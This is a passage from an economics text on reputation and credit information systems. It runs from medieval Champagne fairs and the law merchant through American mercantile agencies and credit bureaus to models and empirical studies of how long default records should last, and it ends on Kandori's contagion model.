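Their explanation of the fairs' decline points to another limit of the model. In January 1297 the French king's officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods for the crown's benefit. The crown had also been extracting large payments from Italian merchants. Tax revenue from five of the six fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9. A record of which merchants had cheated could not have protected traders from the king. Exclusion from a fair is also a weaker threat when the fair is shrinking.

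### Did merchants share a law?

Milgrom and colleagues also claimed that by the end of the eleventh century the law merchant governed most commercial transactions in Europe and provided uniform standards in many places. They relied on earlier work by the economist Bruce Benson. In *It Takes Two Invisible Hands to Make a Market*, Benson (2010) still describes customary law that was privately made, adjudicated and enforced, and he argues that such law develops wherever commerce does.

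Legal historians have found little to support this. *From St. Ives to Cyberspace* (Sachs 2006) uses the court rolls of the fair of St Ives in England, the most extensive surviving records of the period. Sachs found that local authorities had substantial control over merchants, and that commercial customs and rules differed considerably between towns and fairs. *Conflict Resolution at a Medieval English Fair* (Sachs 2012) adds that merchants often sued in the fair courts, which were local courts of general jurisdiction with formal procedures and traditional methods of proof.

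Kadens (2012), in *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant*, doubts that merchants even needed a shared body of law. She argues that the most widespread commercial rules came from contracts and statutes, and that brokers and other intermediaries helped merchants cope with local customs. Kadens (2004), in *Order within Law, Variety within Custom*, argues that custom worked within a framework of police power and might have failed to regulate commerce without it.

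In *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, Dyble (2025) reports that archival research has produced virtually no evidence of a universal customary law. The term *lex mercatoria* ("merchant law") appears in medieval England but not on the Continent, and English sources use it almost entirely for special procedures, such as those for settling merchants' disputes, rather than for rules about what merchants owed each other.

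The game needs only a judge and two traders who agree on what counts as cheating in their deal, and the custom of a single fair can provide that without a universal law. Uniform rules would matter more if traders in other towns had to use the record. A merchant in Bruges could not easily interpret an unpaid judgment from Provins if the two towns had different ideas of what a seller owed a buyer. Milgrom and colleagues admit that their model doesn't explain how news of a cheat got from one trading centre to another.

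Milgrom and colleagues also call their model a stylization, not set in a particular place or time. If the historians are right, the fairs are not evidence that international trade could flourish without public courts. The mathematics still applies to anyone who keeps a record and cannot force people to pay. The record-keeper must make complaining worthwhile, give traders a reason to check the record, and set penalties low enough that a cheat would rather pay than leave the market. Milgrom and colleagues' broader claim, that some institutions exist to spread information about offenders, does not depend on Champagne either. They also cite the public stocks and pillories of seventeenth-century New England.

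### When a town answered for one debtor

In *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange*, Greif instead attributes merchants' ability to trust strangers to what he calls the community responsibility system, which requires no record of any individual's conduct. Suppose a merchant from Florence owes money to a merchant from Ypres and does not pay. The creditor first goes to the court in Florence. If that court doesn't make the debtor pay, the court in Ypres seizes the goods of any Florentine it can find, and may imprison him.

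Florence can avoid this by giving up its trade with Ypres. If that trade is valuable, Florence has a reason to judge its own citizen fairly, even though its court would otherwise favour him.

The arrangement can deter someone who has too little at stake himself. In the law merchant example, a trader whose future trade at the fair was worth 6 would abscond rather than pay a debt of 10. But if twenty of his fellow townsmen have equally good prospects there, their future trade is worth 120 in total, and the town has a strong reason to make him pay.

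It also lets a creditor deal with a stranger knowing only which town he belongs to. Greif (2006), in *The Birth of Impersonal Exchange*, calls this impersonal exchange, defined as trade that doesn't depend on meeting the same partner again, knowing his past conduct or being able to report him to others. *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange* presents this as an economic advantage, because traders didn't have to build a reputation with each new partner or pay for an effective central legal system.

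Greif cites the Champagne fairs as a leading example, and Edwards and Ogilvie dispute this too. They accept that after 1260 the wardens could threaten a whole group. If a debtor had left, the wardens wrote to the authorities where he was living, asking them to make him pay or send him back. After at least three letters, they could threaten to exclude that place's merchants from the fairs. But this was a public procedure, and it targeted the court that had failed to act rather than the debtor's community.

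A case from 1299–1300 shows the difference. The wardens asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine who owed 1,600 livres to a merchant from Prato. The mayor heard the Florentine's account and decided that he owed nothing. The wardens then threatened to ban the merchants of London, although the debtor came from Florence.

This is good evidence against Greif's description of who was responsible. But the incentive is much the same, because Londoners who had nothing to do with the debt stood to lose their trade unless their mayor made a foreigner pay.

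The threat of a ban was also slow and unreliable. London put the wardens off for seven years in one case, and merchants from Cahors attended the fairs in 1264 despite a ban. Edwards and Ogilvie still think the threat had some effect, because creditors would not have paid for the letters if they never worked. But they find only two bans or threatened bans before 1260. One secured a loan to a foreign ruler, and the other concerned the robbery of travelling merchants. By then the fairs had flourished for eighty years, so collective punishment cannot explain their rise.

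Greif himself thinks the system began to give way to individual responsibility in the late thirteenth century. In *On the Social Foundations and Historical Development of Institutions*, Greif (1997) attributes the change to the size of communities, differences among their members and movement between them. Movement is a problem for any system that punishes a group, because a debtor can settle in another town and leave his former neighbours to face the reprisals.

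## Mercantile agencies and credit bureaus since 1841

American wholesalers in the 1830s also had trouble with debtors who moved. Every spring and autumn, storekeepers from all over the country came to New York to buy goods, often on six or twelve months' credit. A storekeeper who failed in one state could start again in another, and no town was responsible for his debts.

Wholesalers asked strangers for letters of recommendation. Lewis Tappan, who sold silk in New York with his brother Arthur, gave credit to southern customers who brought "respectable letters". Lauer (2008) explains in *The Good Consumer* that such letters were easy to get and that the brothers lost heavily by trusting them. The panic of 1837, in which one unpaid debt led to another, nearly bankrupted Tappan. In 1841 he opened the Mercantile Agency, which sold its subscribers reports on the traders who asked them for credit.

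### Reports from the trader's home town

A few large firms had already paid for investigations. From 1829 the London bank Baring Brothers employed a retired Boston attorney, who travelled from Maine to Louisiana asking about local businesses. This was slow and expensive. Tappan relied on people, mostly lawyers, who already lived near the traders they reported on. He paid them nothing, but the agency sent them its subscribers' debt-collection work in return for their reports. He had more than 300 of these correspondents in 1844, and by the early 1870s his successors had more than 10,000.

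Clerks copied the reports into ledgers, replacing the correspondent's name with a code. A subscriber came to the office and handed in a trader's name, and a clerk behind a screened counter read out the entry. The subscriber could take notes but could not have a copy.

The annual fee depended on the subscriber's revenue, not on how many reports he requested. Olegario's *Credit-Reporting Agencies* gives a range from $50 for small firms to $300 for those with revenues above $400,000. In the law merchant model, traders pay for each query, and the model needs a special rule to stop them from skipping queries. Once a wholesaler had paid Tappan, he could make another query for no extra fee by walking to the office. In 1861 the department store A. T. Stewart made 10,000 requests and paid $1,500, or 15 cents each.

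The law merchant's list held only unpaid judgments, whereas Tappan's correspondents wrote down whatever might help a creditor predict repayment. They seldom knew how promptly a trader had paid his other suppliers, because American suppliers did not systematically exchange such information until the end of the century, so they described his "character" instead. According to Olegario, this was shorthand for practical questions, such as whether he paid all his suppliers or only the one or two he would name as references, whether his family spent more than the store earned, and whether he drank or gambled. She finds that correspondents generally ignored a trader's religion unless he was Jewish.

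A business failure did not always ruin a trader's record. Oliver Hutchins, a New York shoe dealer, failed several times in the 1850s and still got sympathetic reports because he tried to repay his creditors. The correspondents could thus tell bad luck from dishonesty, which investors in Hajikhameneh and Rubin's experiment could not do.

Other reports were little help. A Philadelphia correspondent wrote that the paper dealer Charles Dull had a poor reputation as a man but would no doubt pay his notes. In 1852 Alfred Herrenschmidt, a leather dealer's son newly arrived in New York, had a rich father and good habits, and his report was glowing. Two years later he was out of business and had reportedly fled to Strasbourg.

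The agencies paid their correspondents in debt-collection work, which gave the correspondents mixed motives. Olegario thinks the arrangement worked well enough, because the agencies warned lawyers that a reputation for late or careless reports would spread through the network and lose them business. But the agencies also told them that a lawyer who gave early warning of a debtor in trouble might get the job of collecting the debt, so he could profit from bad news about a neighbour. Critics at the time accused young lawyers of exaggerating for this reason. In 1883 one reporter remarked that most country towns had two business factions, and that if he belonged to one, the other would swear he was unfair.

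### Libel suits and ratings

Subscribers sometimes told a trader what the agency had reported about him, and some traders sued. John and Horace Beardsley, of Norwalk, Ohio, sued in 1851, claiming a report had prevented them from buying goods in New York. A correspondent had written that John's wife was about to file for divorce and alimony, which would put the partners out of business. Benjamin Douglass, who had succeeded Tappan, spent twenty days in jail rather than name any correspondent in Norwalk. The Beardsleys won at first, but in 1870 the Supreme Court reversed the decision on a technicality.

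In 1854 a New York engraver, Waterman Ormsby, sued over a mercantile agency's report that he was a counterfeiter and had left his wife for a prostitute. Lauer explains that he lost because the agency had acted without deliberate malice and had given the report to a subscriber in strict confidence. Other courts took decades to settle how far this privilege for confidential reports went, but they generally sided with the agencies.

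A shared record deters misconduct better when more of a trader's later partners can see it, but an agency that relied on confidentiality as its legal defence was safest when few people could. Secrecy also made mistakes harder to correct, since a trader could not dispute a report without knowing what was in it.

John Bradstreet, a former dry-goods merchant who ran a rival agency, took the risk of sharing credit information with more readers. He first sent out sheets on which numbers after a dealer's name stood for phrases such as "making money" and "credits prudently". In 1857 he published a book that rated about 17,000 people and firms in nine cities. Tappan's old agency, soon to be R. G. Dun and Company, feared libel suits and the loss of its secrets. But it was losing customers to Bradstreet's book, so it published its own in 1859, bound in leather and fitted with a lock.

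Dun's grades ran from A No. 1, for unlimited credit, down to 4. Each trader got separate grades for three types of creditor and an overall grade. From 1864 the book also ranked traders by their estimated capital. A grade settled the question that Dull's report had left open, but subscribers could no longer see what the correspondent had based the grade on.

Dun's first book had about 20,000 entries. Olegario reports that the number had passed 430,000 by 1870 and 760,000 by 1880, and was close to 1.3 million in 1900.

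Accuracy improved more slowly. The agencies began to hire full-time reporters in the 1860s, partly to check on correspondents whose accounts disagreed. In the 1870s they started sending business owners financial statement forms, but many owners ignored these well into the 1890s. In 1900 the National Association of Credit Men surveyed its members, who used the reports at work. Nearly 60 percent of the reports they had received from Dun and Bradstreet either lacked a financial statement or were more than a year old.

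### Consumer bureaus

Shops that sold to households on credit had many more customers to check, each owing much less. They also had better evidence than Tappan's lawyers, because their own ledgers showed who paid on time. Shopkeepers in London's West End had been pooling this information since 1801, in a society that had about 2,000 members at its peak. American consumer credit bureaus began to appear in 1870. They too drew on creditors' own dealings with customers, although creditors kept asking about character well into the twentieth century.

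Most American bureaus started as local non-profit associations of merchants. In the 1950s companies began to buy them up, and Equifax, Trans Union and TRW, whose credit business is now part of Experian, eventually formed a national system. The number of independent bureaus fell from about 2,000 to about 400 in roughly the fifteen years before 2000, and those that remained sold their information to the three national companies.

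Banks, card companies and other creditors now send the bureaus regular updates on what each customer owes and whether they have paid on time. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 allows a bureau to give a person's file only to someone who is considering that person for a loan, an insurance policy or a job, or who has another purpose the Act permits. Consumers may also see their own files and dispute mistakes, which Dun's subjects could not do.

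Creditors in the United States report to credit bureaus voluntarily. By 2015, private bureaus that depend on voluntary reports covered almost everyone in the United States, Britain, Japan, Germany and Canada. Some countries have government-run public registries, which get most of their information from banks. Germany set up the first in 1934.

### Why rival lenders share data

A bank that keeps its customers' records to itself can charge a reliable borrower more than his record justifies, because other banks cannot tell him from an unreliable one. If it shares the records, other banks can try to win him with a lower rate.

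Pagano and Jappelli (1993), in *Information Sharing in Credit Markets*, model when banks will share information about borrowers with each other. In their model, each bank knows the borrowers in its own area but not those who arrive from elsewhere. A bank that shares learns about the newcomers but loses its exclusive knowledge of the people it already serves. Banks have more reason to share when borrowers move often and differ widely in risk, when the credit market is large, and when technology makes it cheap to exchange records. They have less reason when they fear that new competitors will enter.

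Sharing records can also increase lending. Suppose that half of the newcomers to a town are safe and always repay, while the other half repay only 60 percent of the time. A lender who cannot tell them apart can expect to collect 80 percent of what they owe her, so she must ask for 125 on a loan of 100 to break even. A safe borrower whose venture will bring in only 120 won't take the loan. If only risky borrowers remain, she must ask for 167. If lenders in the newcomers' old towns share their records, she can lend to safe borrowers for little more than 100.

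Pagano and Jappelli compared countries around 1990 and found, as expected, that lenders shared more information about borrowers where households moved often and borrowed a lot. Sharing was widespread in Japan, Britain and the United States, and minimal in Belgium and Italy.

Nineteenth-century Americans moved often, yet suppliers' own early attempts to share information failed. New York wholesalers formed a society in the 1820s and hired a credit investigator, but the society did not last, and no national group of wholesalers succeeded until 1888. Olegario suggests that mobility was the obstacle, because a local society could not trace someone who had moved to another state. An agency with branches could trace them, and it did not need rivals to agree to share information because it sold its reports to anyone who paid.

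### Why sharing less can discipline more

In the boycott model all traders are alike, so partners need to know only whether someone has cheated. Borrowers, however, differ in ability, and lenders learn about this too. *Sharing Default Information as a Borrower Discipline Device* (Padilla and Pagano, 1999) shows that borrowers may try harder to repay if lenders share only defaults than if they share everything they know.

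In one example, half of borrowers are able and half are weak. On a first loan, weak borrowers default a quarter of the time whatever they do. Able borrowers never default if they take care and default a quarter of the time if they don't, but taking care costs them 4 more than it earns them on that loan. Everyone then wants a second loan of 100. Able borrowers always repay this one, and weak borrowers again default a quarter of the time. Lenders compete, so they charge just enough to break even.

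Suppose first that lenders share only records of defaults and expect able borrowers to take care. They assume that anyone who has defaulted is weak, and ask him for 133. They ask a borrower with a clean record for 112, because he is more likely to be able. An able borrower who defaults pays 21 more for his second loan. Carelessness gives him a one-in-four chance of paying this extra amount, which costs him 5.3 on average, or 4.8 in today's terms if δ is 0.9. That is more than the 4 he would gain by being careless, so he takes care.

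If lenders also share what they know about ability, they ask an able borrower for 100 whether or not he has defaulted. Defaulting no longer makes his second loan more expensive, so he doesn't make the effort to avoid it.

The discipline in this example depends on what lenders expect. If they thought that able borrowers were careless too, they would learn nothing about ability from a default. They would then charge everyone 114, so able borrowers would have no reason to take care. Padilla and Pagano show that lenders can sometimes get borrowers to make the ideal effort by adjusting which facts they share and how accurately they share them.

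But lenders also use records to decide whom to lend to, and more detail usually helps them do that. Barron and Staten, whom Olegario cites, report that detailed bureau files, with both good and bad payment histories, predicted how bank-card applicants would behave up to 52 percent better than application forms alone. Lenders may therefore have to choose between identifying risky borrowers and giving good borrowers a reason to be careful.

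### Screening or discipline?

Defaults may fall after a credit bureau opens because lenders turn away people who would not have repaid, or because borrowers try harder to repay. McIntosh and Wydick (2004), in *A Decomposition of Screening and Incentive Effects in Credit Information Systems*, call the first the screening effect and the second the incentive effect. Lenders can use a record to screen applicants even if it deters no one from defaulting. Community enforcement depends on the incentive effect, but most real changes in credit reporting produce both effects at once.

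This limits what comparisons between countries can prove. In *Private Credit in 129 Countries*, Djankov, McLiesh and Shleifer (2007) found that private credit was a larger share of national output in countries where the law protected creditors better, and also in countries with a credit bureau or public registry. Legal protection mattered relatively more in richer countries.

Countries with bureaus may differ from others in many ways, so Djankov and colleagues also studied changes within countries. They found that private credit rose after countries improved information sharing. This is better evidence because comparing a country with itself over time removes the effect of permanent differences between countries. However, a government might set up a registry just when it expects lending to grow. Even if the registry caused the growth, it could have done so by helping lenders pick safer borrowers,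 by making borrowers behave better, or both.

Brown and Zehnder (2007), in *Credit Reporting, Relationship Banking, and Loan Repayment*, studied a laboratory credit market where nobody could force borrowers to repay. They ran the market with and without a registry that showed lenders how borrowers had behaved. In each case, they varied whether a borrower and a lender could choose to deal with each other repeatedly.

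When repeat dealing was impossible, the market collapsed without a registry, because lenders rightly feared that borrowers would keep the money. With a registry, borrowers repaid much more often because they expected a good record to get them further loans. When repeat dealing was possible, the registry made almost no difference to repayment, because borrowers who wanted another loan from the same lender already had a reason to repay. A shared record therefore adds little discipline where bilateral punishment, in which the lender refuses to deal again with a borrower who defaults, works well.

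Even a lender's own records are no use if a defaulter can borrow again under another name. This was a risk in rural Malawi, where lenders had no reliable way to identify people. For *Credit Market Consequences of Improved Personal Identification* (2012), Giné, Goldberg and Yang randomly chose which loan applicants to fingerprint. The sample was 3,206 paprika farmers in 214 clubs, according to *Borrower Responses to Fingerprinting for Loan Enforcement in Malawi*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes such trials.

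Fingerprinting substantially raised repayment among the borrowers whom Giné and colleagues had judged most likely to default. It had no effect on the rest, who presumably meant to repay anyway. Giné and colleagues attribute the improvement to borrowers taking smaller loans, which left less to default on, and diverting less of the fertiliser bought with the loan away from their paprika. The change in fertiliser use is direct evidence of discipline, because farmers behaved differently after they had the money. The smaller loans are a form of selection, since the riskiest borrowers ended up with less credit. But the fingerprints helped a single lender enforce its own threats, so the experiment does not show what happens when rival lenders share a record.

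*The Supply- and Demand-Side Impacts of Credit Market Information in Guatemala* (de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet, 2016) provides the cleanest separation of screening from discipline. A Guatemalan microfinance lender, which made small loans to people banks seldom serve, began using a credit bureau in one branch after another without telling its borrowers. Borrowers could not respond to a record they did not know about, so comparing branches that had started using the bureau with those that had not measures the effect of screening.

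A year later, de Janvry and colleagues ran a course for the lender's clients on how the bureau worked, and chose at random who would take it. J-PAL puts this sample at 5,000 borrowers. The lender could now see everyone's record, so any difference between borrowers who took the course and those who didn't must come from the borrowers' side. De Janvry and colleagues argue that without such an experiment, it is impossible to separate the effect of what lenders know from the effect of what borrowers think lenders know, because the two usually change together.

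Both effects were real. The bureau made the lender much more efficient through screening alone, while clients knew nothing about it, and the gains grew once the course taught clients the rules. This suggests that a shared record can deter people only if they know about it.

Good borrowers gained from the bureau, but according to J-PAL's *Providing Credit Information to Borrowers to Improve Repayment in Guatemala*, the lender screened out weaker ones, particularly women. De Janvry and colleagues still favour introducing bureaus where lenders compete intensely, because bureaus are a cheap way to improve information. They also want help for people who lose access to credit as a result.

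## How long a bad record should last

A borrower whom lenders reject because of an old default may have become a good risk since then. In most industrialised countries, the law removes the default from his credit record after a set time. This removal, called expiry, gives him a second chance, but it also hides useful information from lenders and shortens the punishment that deters other borrowers from defaulting.

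### Legal limits

The U.S. Fair Credit Reporting Act bars credit bureaus from reporting bankruptcies more than ten years old. For lawsuits, judgments and arrests, the limit is seven years or until the statute of limitations runs out, whichever is later (U.S. Code, *Requirements relating to information contained in consumer reports*, 2011). Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, gives seven years for other adverse items too, so the unpaid debts behind a bankruptcy leave the file about three years before the bankruptcy does. These limits don't cover lenders' own records, so a bank that lost money in a customer's bankruptcy twelve years ago can apparently still refuse him a card because of it.

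Sweden's limit is three years, while Norway and Finland delete an entry as soon as the borrower repays the debt. Bos and Nakamura (2014), in *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?*, take this variety as a sign that there is no consensus on the best length. Swedish law also forbids lenders to store information from a borrower's file, so they may not keep their own copy of an entry after it expires.

American politicians have long argued about medical debt, which often reflects bad luck. In 2010 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop credit bureaus from using paid-off medical debts, but it stalled. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued a rule to remove medical debt from the reports that lenders use, but a federal court in Texas struck it down that July. Unpaid medical bills can therefore still appear in a file unless state law or the bureaus'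 own policies keep them out. The ordinary time limit for accounts placed for collection was still in force in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Requirements relating to information contained in consumer reports*.

### The shortest flag that deters

Suppose that everyone refuses to deal with a known cheat, as in the boycott model, but takes him back after T periods. He gains g now and loses a profit of 1 in each of the next T periods. Honesty is at least as good when

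g ≤ δ + δ² + … + δ^T = δ(1−δ^T)/(1−δ).

With g = 3 and δ = 0.9, he loses 2.4 from three periods of exclusion and 3.1 from four, so the shortest flag that deters him lasts four periods. He would lose 9 from a permanent flag, but the periods after the fourth achieve nothing if four are enough to stop everyone from cheating.

A long-lasting flag does more harm when honest people are sometimes flagged by mistake. Suppose a flag shuts a trader out until it expires, and 5 percent of honest traders with clean records are wrongly flagged in each period. An honest trader then trades for 20 periods on average before being flagged. If a flag lasts four periods, he is shut out for an average of 4 in every 24 periods, so about 17 percent of honest traders are shut out at any time. If it lasts 20 periods, half of them are.

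Mistakes also weaken deterrence, because a clean record is worth less to someone who may lose it anyway. Let e be the error rate and V the value of a clean record to an honest trader. He earns 1 now. In the next period he still has a clean record with probability 1−e, and otherwise he has to wait T periods longer for it. So

V = 1 + δ(1−e)V + eδ^(T+1)V.

A cheat gets 1+g now and has a clean record again after T periods of exclusion, which is worth 1 + g + δ^(T+1)V. If we write D for δ(1−δ^T), honesty is at least as good when

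g ≤ (1−e)D/(1−δ+eD).

Without errors, this is the same as the earlier condition. The table shows how much difference they make when δ is 0.9.

| Gain from cheating, g | Shortest flag that deters, no errors | Shortest flag that deters, 5% errors | Honest traders carrying that flag at any time, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 periods | 2 periods | 9% |
| 3 | 4 periods | 6 periods | 23% |
| 5 | 8 periods | 15 periods | 43% |
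| 8 | 21 periods | none is long enough | – |

In the last row, even a permanent flag fails to deter cheating. Each extra period adds to the cheat's punishment, but it also adds to the time that honest traders lose to false flags, which makes the clean record that the cheat gives up less valuable. Such a market needs fewer mistakes in its records.

Many entries in real files resemble these mistakes. In Sweden, a claim for as little as 100 kronor, about $13, can put an arrear on someone's file. Parking tickets are among the most common causes, and Bos and Nakamura note that some arrears come from forgetfulness or a legal dispute.

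### Why it can help to hide the date

So far we have assumed that everyone refuses to deal with a flagged trader until the flag expires. *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2019) shows that this assumption can fail when partners see exactly when he cheated.

A lender may meet a borrower who is in the last of his four periods of exclusion. If he repays her, his file will be clean in the next period, but if he defaults, he will be shut out for another four. A borrower with a clean file faces the same choice, and he repays. The lender can therefore expect this borrower to repay too, so she profits by lending to him.

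Every other lender can work this out as well, so exclusion really lasts only three periods, which is too short to deter anyone when g = 3. A longer limit does not solve the problem. If exclusion is supposed to last 20 periods, lenders will deal with borrowers in the twentieth. That makes the nineteenth period the last one, so they will deal with borrowers in the nineteenth too, and so on until the punishment is too short to work. Bhaskar and Thomas conclude that no trust can survive. (Their result covers equilibria that still hold when each person's payoffs vary slightly in ways that others cannot see.)

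Exclusion can survive if the report shows only whether the borrower has defaulted within the last four periods. Lenders then cannot tell who is about to regain a clean file from who has just defaulted. The difference matters because someone who has just defaulted has little to lose by doing it again:

| Periods of exclusion left, including this one | Cost of defaulting again | Would he repay, if g = 3? |
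|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | No |
| 3 | 1.4 | No |
| 2 | 2.2 | No |
| 1 | 3.1 | Yes |

If flagged borrowers are spread evenly over the four periods, three out of four would default. A lender who gains 1 from an honest borrower and loses ℓ to a dishonest one expects to lose money on them if ℓ is more than a third, so she will refuse them all even if nobody would punish her for lending.

Swedish credit files work much like this, because they show an arrear but not its date. Lenders there also seem to care mostly about whether a file is clean. Swedish credit scores estimate the probability of default on a scale from 0 to 100. Bos and Nakamura found that the score improves by 14 points on average when the last arrear disappears from a file, but by only two when others remain.

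American lenders can see how old a bankruptcy is, and many do lend to recent bankrupts. Musto cites a study by Staten, who found that 16 percent of bankrupts had a new credit relationship within a year of filing and 53 percent had one within five years. Staten saw this as a failure of coordination. Creditors as a group would like people to expect little credit after a bankruptcy, but each may find a recent bankrupt an attractive customer. Lenders in Bhaskar and Thomas's model face the same temptation. American lenders have another reason to lend to recent bankrupts, because a person who has had debts discharged under Chapter 7, the most common form of personal bankruptcy, cannot have new ones discharged in the same way for several years.

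### When forgetting makes people better off

In these models, expiry limits the harm from mistakes. It can also be useful when entries are accurate, because lenders use them to judge what kind of borrower someone is.

Bos and Nakamura base their predictions on a model by Elul and Gottardi. In the model, some borrowers are safe and never default. Others are risky, and their projects are worth financing only if the borrower makes an effort, which makes default less likely but does not rule it out. Lenders cannot tell the two types apart until someone defaults. If they remember the default, they never lend to that person again. As risky borrowers default and lose access to credit, the borrowers with clean files become safer on average, so lenders charge them less.

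A lower interest rate gives a risky borrower more to lose, so he works harder to avoid default. If he then defaults through bad luck, permanent exclusion ends projects that were worth financing. Forgetting the default lets him borrow again at the same rate as safe borrowers, so he has good reason to keep making an effort. But forgetting also gives everyone less to fear from default, and safe borrowers pay higher rates because there are more risky ones among them. Forgetting therefore does most harm early in a borrower's life, when rates are high and he makes little effort anyway, and most good later.

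Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, in *Memory and Markets*, study sellers whose quality changes over time and who get feedback from buyers. They find that if the average seller is bad enough, a market with unlimited records always breaks down. An example suggests why. Suppose buyers will deal only with sellers who have at least a 50 percent chance of being good, but only 40 percent of sellers are good in the long run. A seller who was bad years ago now has an almost 40 percent chance of being good, so buyers who can see his old record still avoid him. Every good seller eventually turns bad, and once buyers discover this, they never return to him.

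Erasing old bad records can keep such a market going, because sellers who get a fresh start mix with those who are still good, and buyers may be willing to risk buying from anyone in the group. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo find that it is best to keep good records for a short time and bad ones for a long but limited time. In the example, if good records lasted for years, buyers could pick out the sellers who had them, and a seller whose bad record had just been erased could no longer mix with those sellers.

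### When American bankruptcies expire

Musto studied what happens when a bankruptcy disappears from an American credit file. The credit bureau Experian gave him files from July 1994 to September 1997 for 44,353 people who had been through a Chapter 7 bankruptcy and 20,000 who had no bankruptcy on file. The law fixes the date when a bankruptcy flag disappears, regardless of the person's circumstances. Musto could therefore compare people before and after they lost their flags, and use bankrupts who still had flags to account for the effect of another year passing.

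People whose files were otherwise good gained most. Bankrupts who had scored just below the median moved ahead of another 19 percent of the population when their flags were removed. For those who started between the 33rd and 50th percentiles, credit limits on bank cards rose by about $1,800 in the tenth year. People with the lowest scores gained almost nothing, because they had other bad marks.

The improvement did not last. Musto followed 2,888 people who had lost their flags by April 1996, and compared them with people who had no bankruptcy on file but had started with the same scores:

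| | April 1996 | September 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score, compared with what the 1994 score predicted | 6 points higher | 8 points lower |
| Total debt, compared with what the 1994 score and debt predicted | $4,956 higher | $8,208 higher |
| Payments at least 30 days late | no clear difference | more likely |

A smaller sample with monthly data suggests that the higher scores lasted less than a year. Musto concludes that removing the flag led to too much credit and eventually to more missed payments, a risk that lenders bore but could not see.

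The evidence for the short-run gains is convincing because bankrupts who kept their flags did not see the same gains. The evidence for the later decline is weaker because it compares former bankrupts with people who had no bankruptcy on file. Former bankrupts might have fared worse than those people even if their flags had stayed.

Musto's comparison also begins too late to measure deterrence, because expecting a flag to be removed can affect how people behave long before it disappears. He points out that people who expect a bankruptcy flag to be removed in a few years have a reason to look after the rest of their credit record until then. But people in financial trouble may be more willing to file for bankruptcy if they know that lenders will eventually stop seeing it.

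### Six months less in Sweden

A change in Sweden comes closer to testing the length of a record. Until 2003 the main Swedish credit bureau removed each arrear at the end of the year in which it turned three, so arrears stayed on record for about three and a half years on average. From October 2003, after a change in the law, it removed each arrear exactly three years after it arose.

Lenders reacted before the new rule took effect. After the government announced it in March 2003, the borrowers banks approved had better scores on average, while applicants' scores hardly changed. Banks became more selective because a clean file was now a slightly less reliable sign of a safe borrower.

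Bos and Nakamura compared two groups of borrowers. Those who got their last arrear between January and August 2000 waited about three years and five months for the bureau to remove it, while those who got theirs in the same months of 2001 waited three years. The random sample of Swedes had only 113 people in the first group and 150 in the second. A separate sample of pawnshop customers had 2,035 in the first and 2,584 in the second.

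Among the pawnshop customers, those who had waited three years were more likely to fall into arrears again one to two years later. The random sample gave an estimate of similar size, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

By then the new rule applied to both groups, so a difference in the penalty for the next default does not explain this. Bos and Nakamura suggest that people learn how long a record lasts from their own experience, so those who had waited longer expected to wait longer again. They also mention the possibility that a longer wait filters out more of the careless, because anyone who falls into arrears again while waiting has to go on waiting. Those who complete a longer wait may therefore be more reliable even if they learned nothing from it.

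More borrowers had clean files under the new rule, and total unsecured lending to households kept rising. Defaults across the population fell slightly. But the whole country changed its rule at once, so there is no group of Swedes still under the old rule to compare with these totals. Banks' stricter standards could also explain some of the fall. Bos and Nakamura claim only that they cannot rule out that the shorter period was better.

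The Swedes whose arrears disappeared also did better than Musto's bankrupts. Two years later, the Swedes' scores were still well above the old level. A bankruptcy is a more deliberate act than a forgotten bill, so it probably predicts future behaviour better. If so, that is a reason to delete small arrears sooner than bankruptcies, as American law does.

### Who pays for a mass deletion

When a bureau erases bad records, lenders know less about everyone, including people who never had one. Suppose borrowers without a default repay 95 percent of the time and those with one repay 70 percent of the time. A lender who can see the records breaks even by asking the first kind for 105 on a loan of 100, and the second for 143. If somebody erases the records, she has to set one price for everybody who looks alike:

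| Share of the group with a past default | Price for everyone after deletion | Change for those with no default |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 107 | +1 |
| 40% | 118 | +12 |

People with a clean record pay much more if they belong to a group where defaults are common, and hardly any more otherwise.

Something like this happened in the United States in 2017, when credit bureaus removed court judgments and other public records, except bankruptcies, from consumer files. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports that a year later, people whose records were removed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits and card debt had each risen by 6 percent. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted from parts of the market where the records had been common to parts where they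 had been rare.

Chile carried out a much larger deletion in 2012, when its credit bureaus had to stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, about a fifth of all adults. In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson, Opazo and Zimmerman estimated how risky each borrower would look to a lender with and without the deleted records. People who now looked safer borrowed 11.8 percent more, and people who now looked riskier borrowed 6.4 percent less. More people looked riskier than safer, so total borrowing fell by 3.5 percent. Those who lost the most were poorer people who had not defaulted but whose credit histories were too short to prove that they were reliable. In Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable*, Zimmerman says that "policies that restrict information hurt the kinds of people you intend to help".

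That is a strong argument against erasing millions of records at once, but it applies less directly to a fixed expiry date. Chile erased defaults that had already happened, so when borrowers decided whether to repay, they did not know their records would soon be erased. With a fixed expiry date, borrowers know the schedule in advance, and lenders still see recent defaults, which are usually the most informative.

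## Theory since 1992: cooperation among strangers without records

Every system described so far depends on somebody keeping or passing on information about past conduct. In Milgrom and colleagues' model, where no two traders ever meet twice, traders always cheat without that information. But in 1992 Kandori showed that a finite community can stay honest even if its members are anonymous and know only their own experience. If real traders could do this, the Maghribis' letters and the law merchant's list were unnecessary.

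### How distrust comes back to the cheat

In Kandori's model, traders pair off at random each round, play the prisoner's dilemma, and never learn whom they are playing. Each follows a contagion strategy, staying honest until someone cheats them and then cheating everyone they meet.

Suppose there are six traders, and A cheats B in the first round. In the second round, A and B both cheat whoever they meet. They have a one-in-five chance of meeting each other, in which case nobody else learns anything. Otherwise they cheat two more traders, and four of the six now cheat. In the third round, the last two honest traders have a one-in-five chance of meeting each other. If they don't, everyone cheats from the fourth round on.

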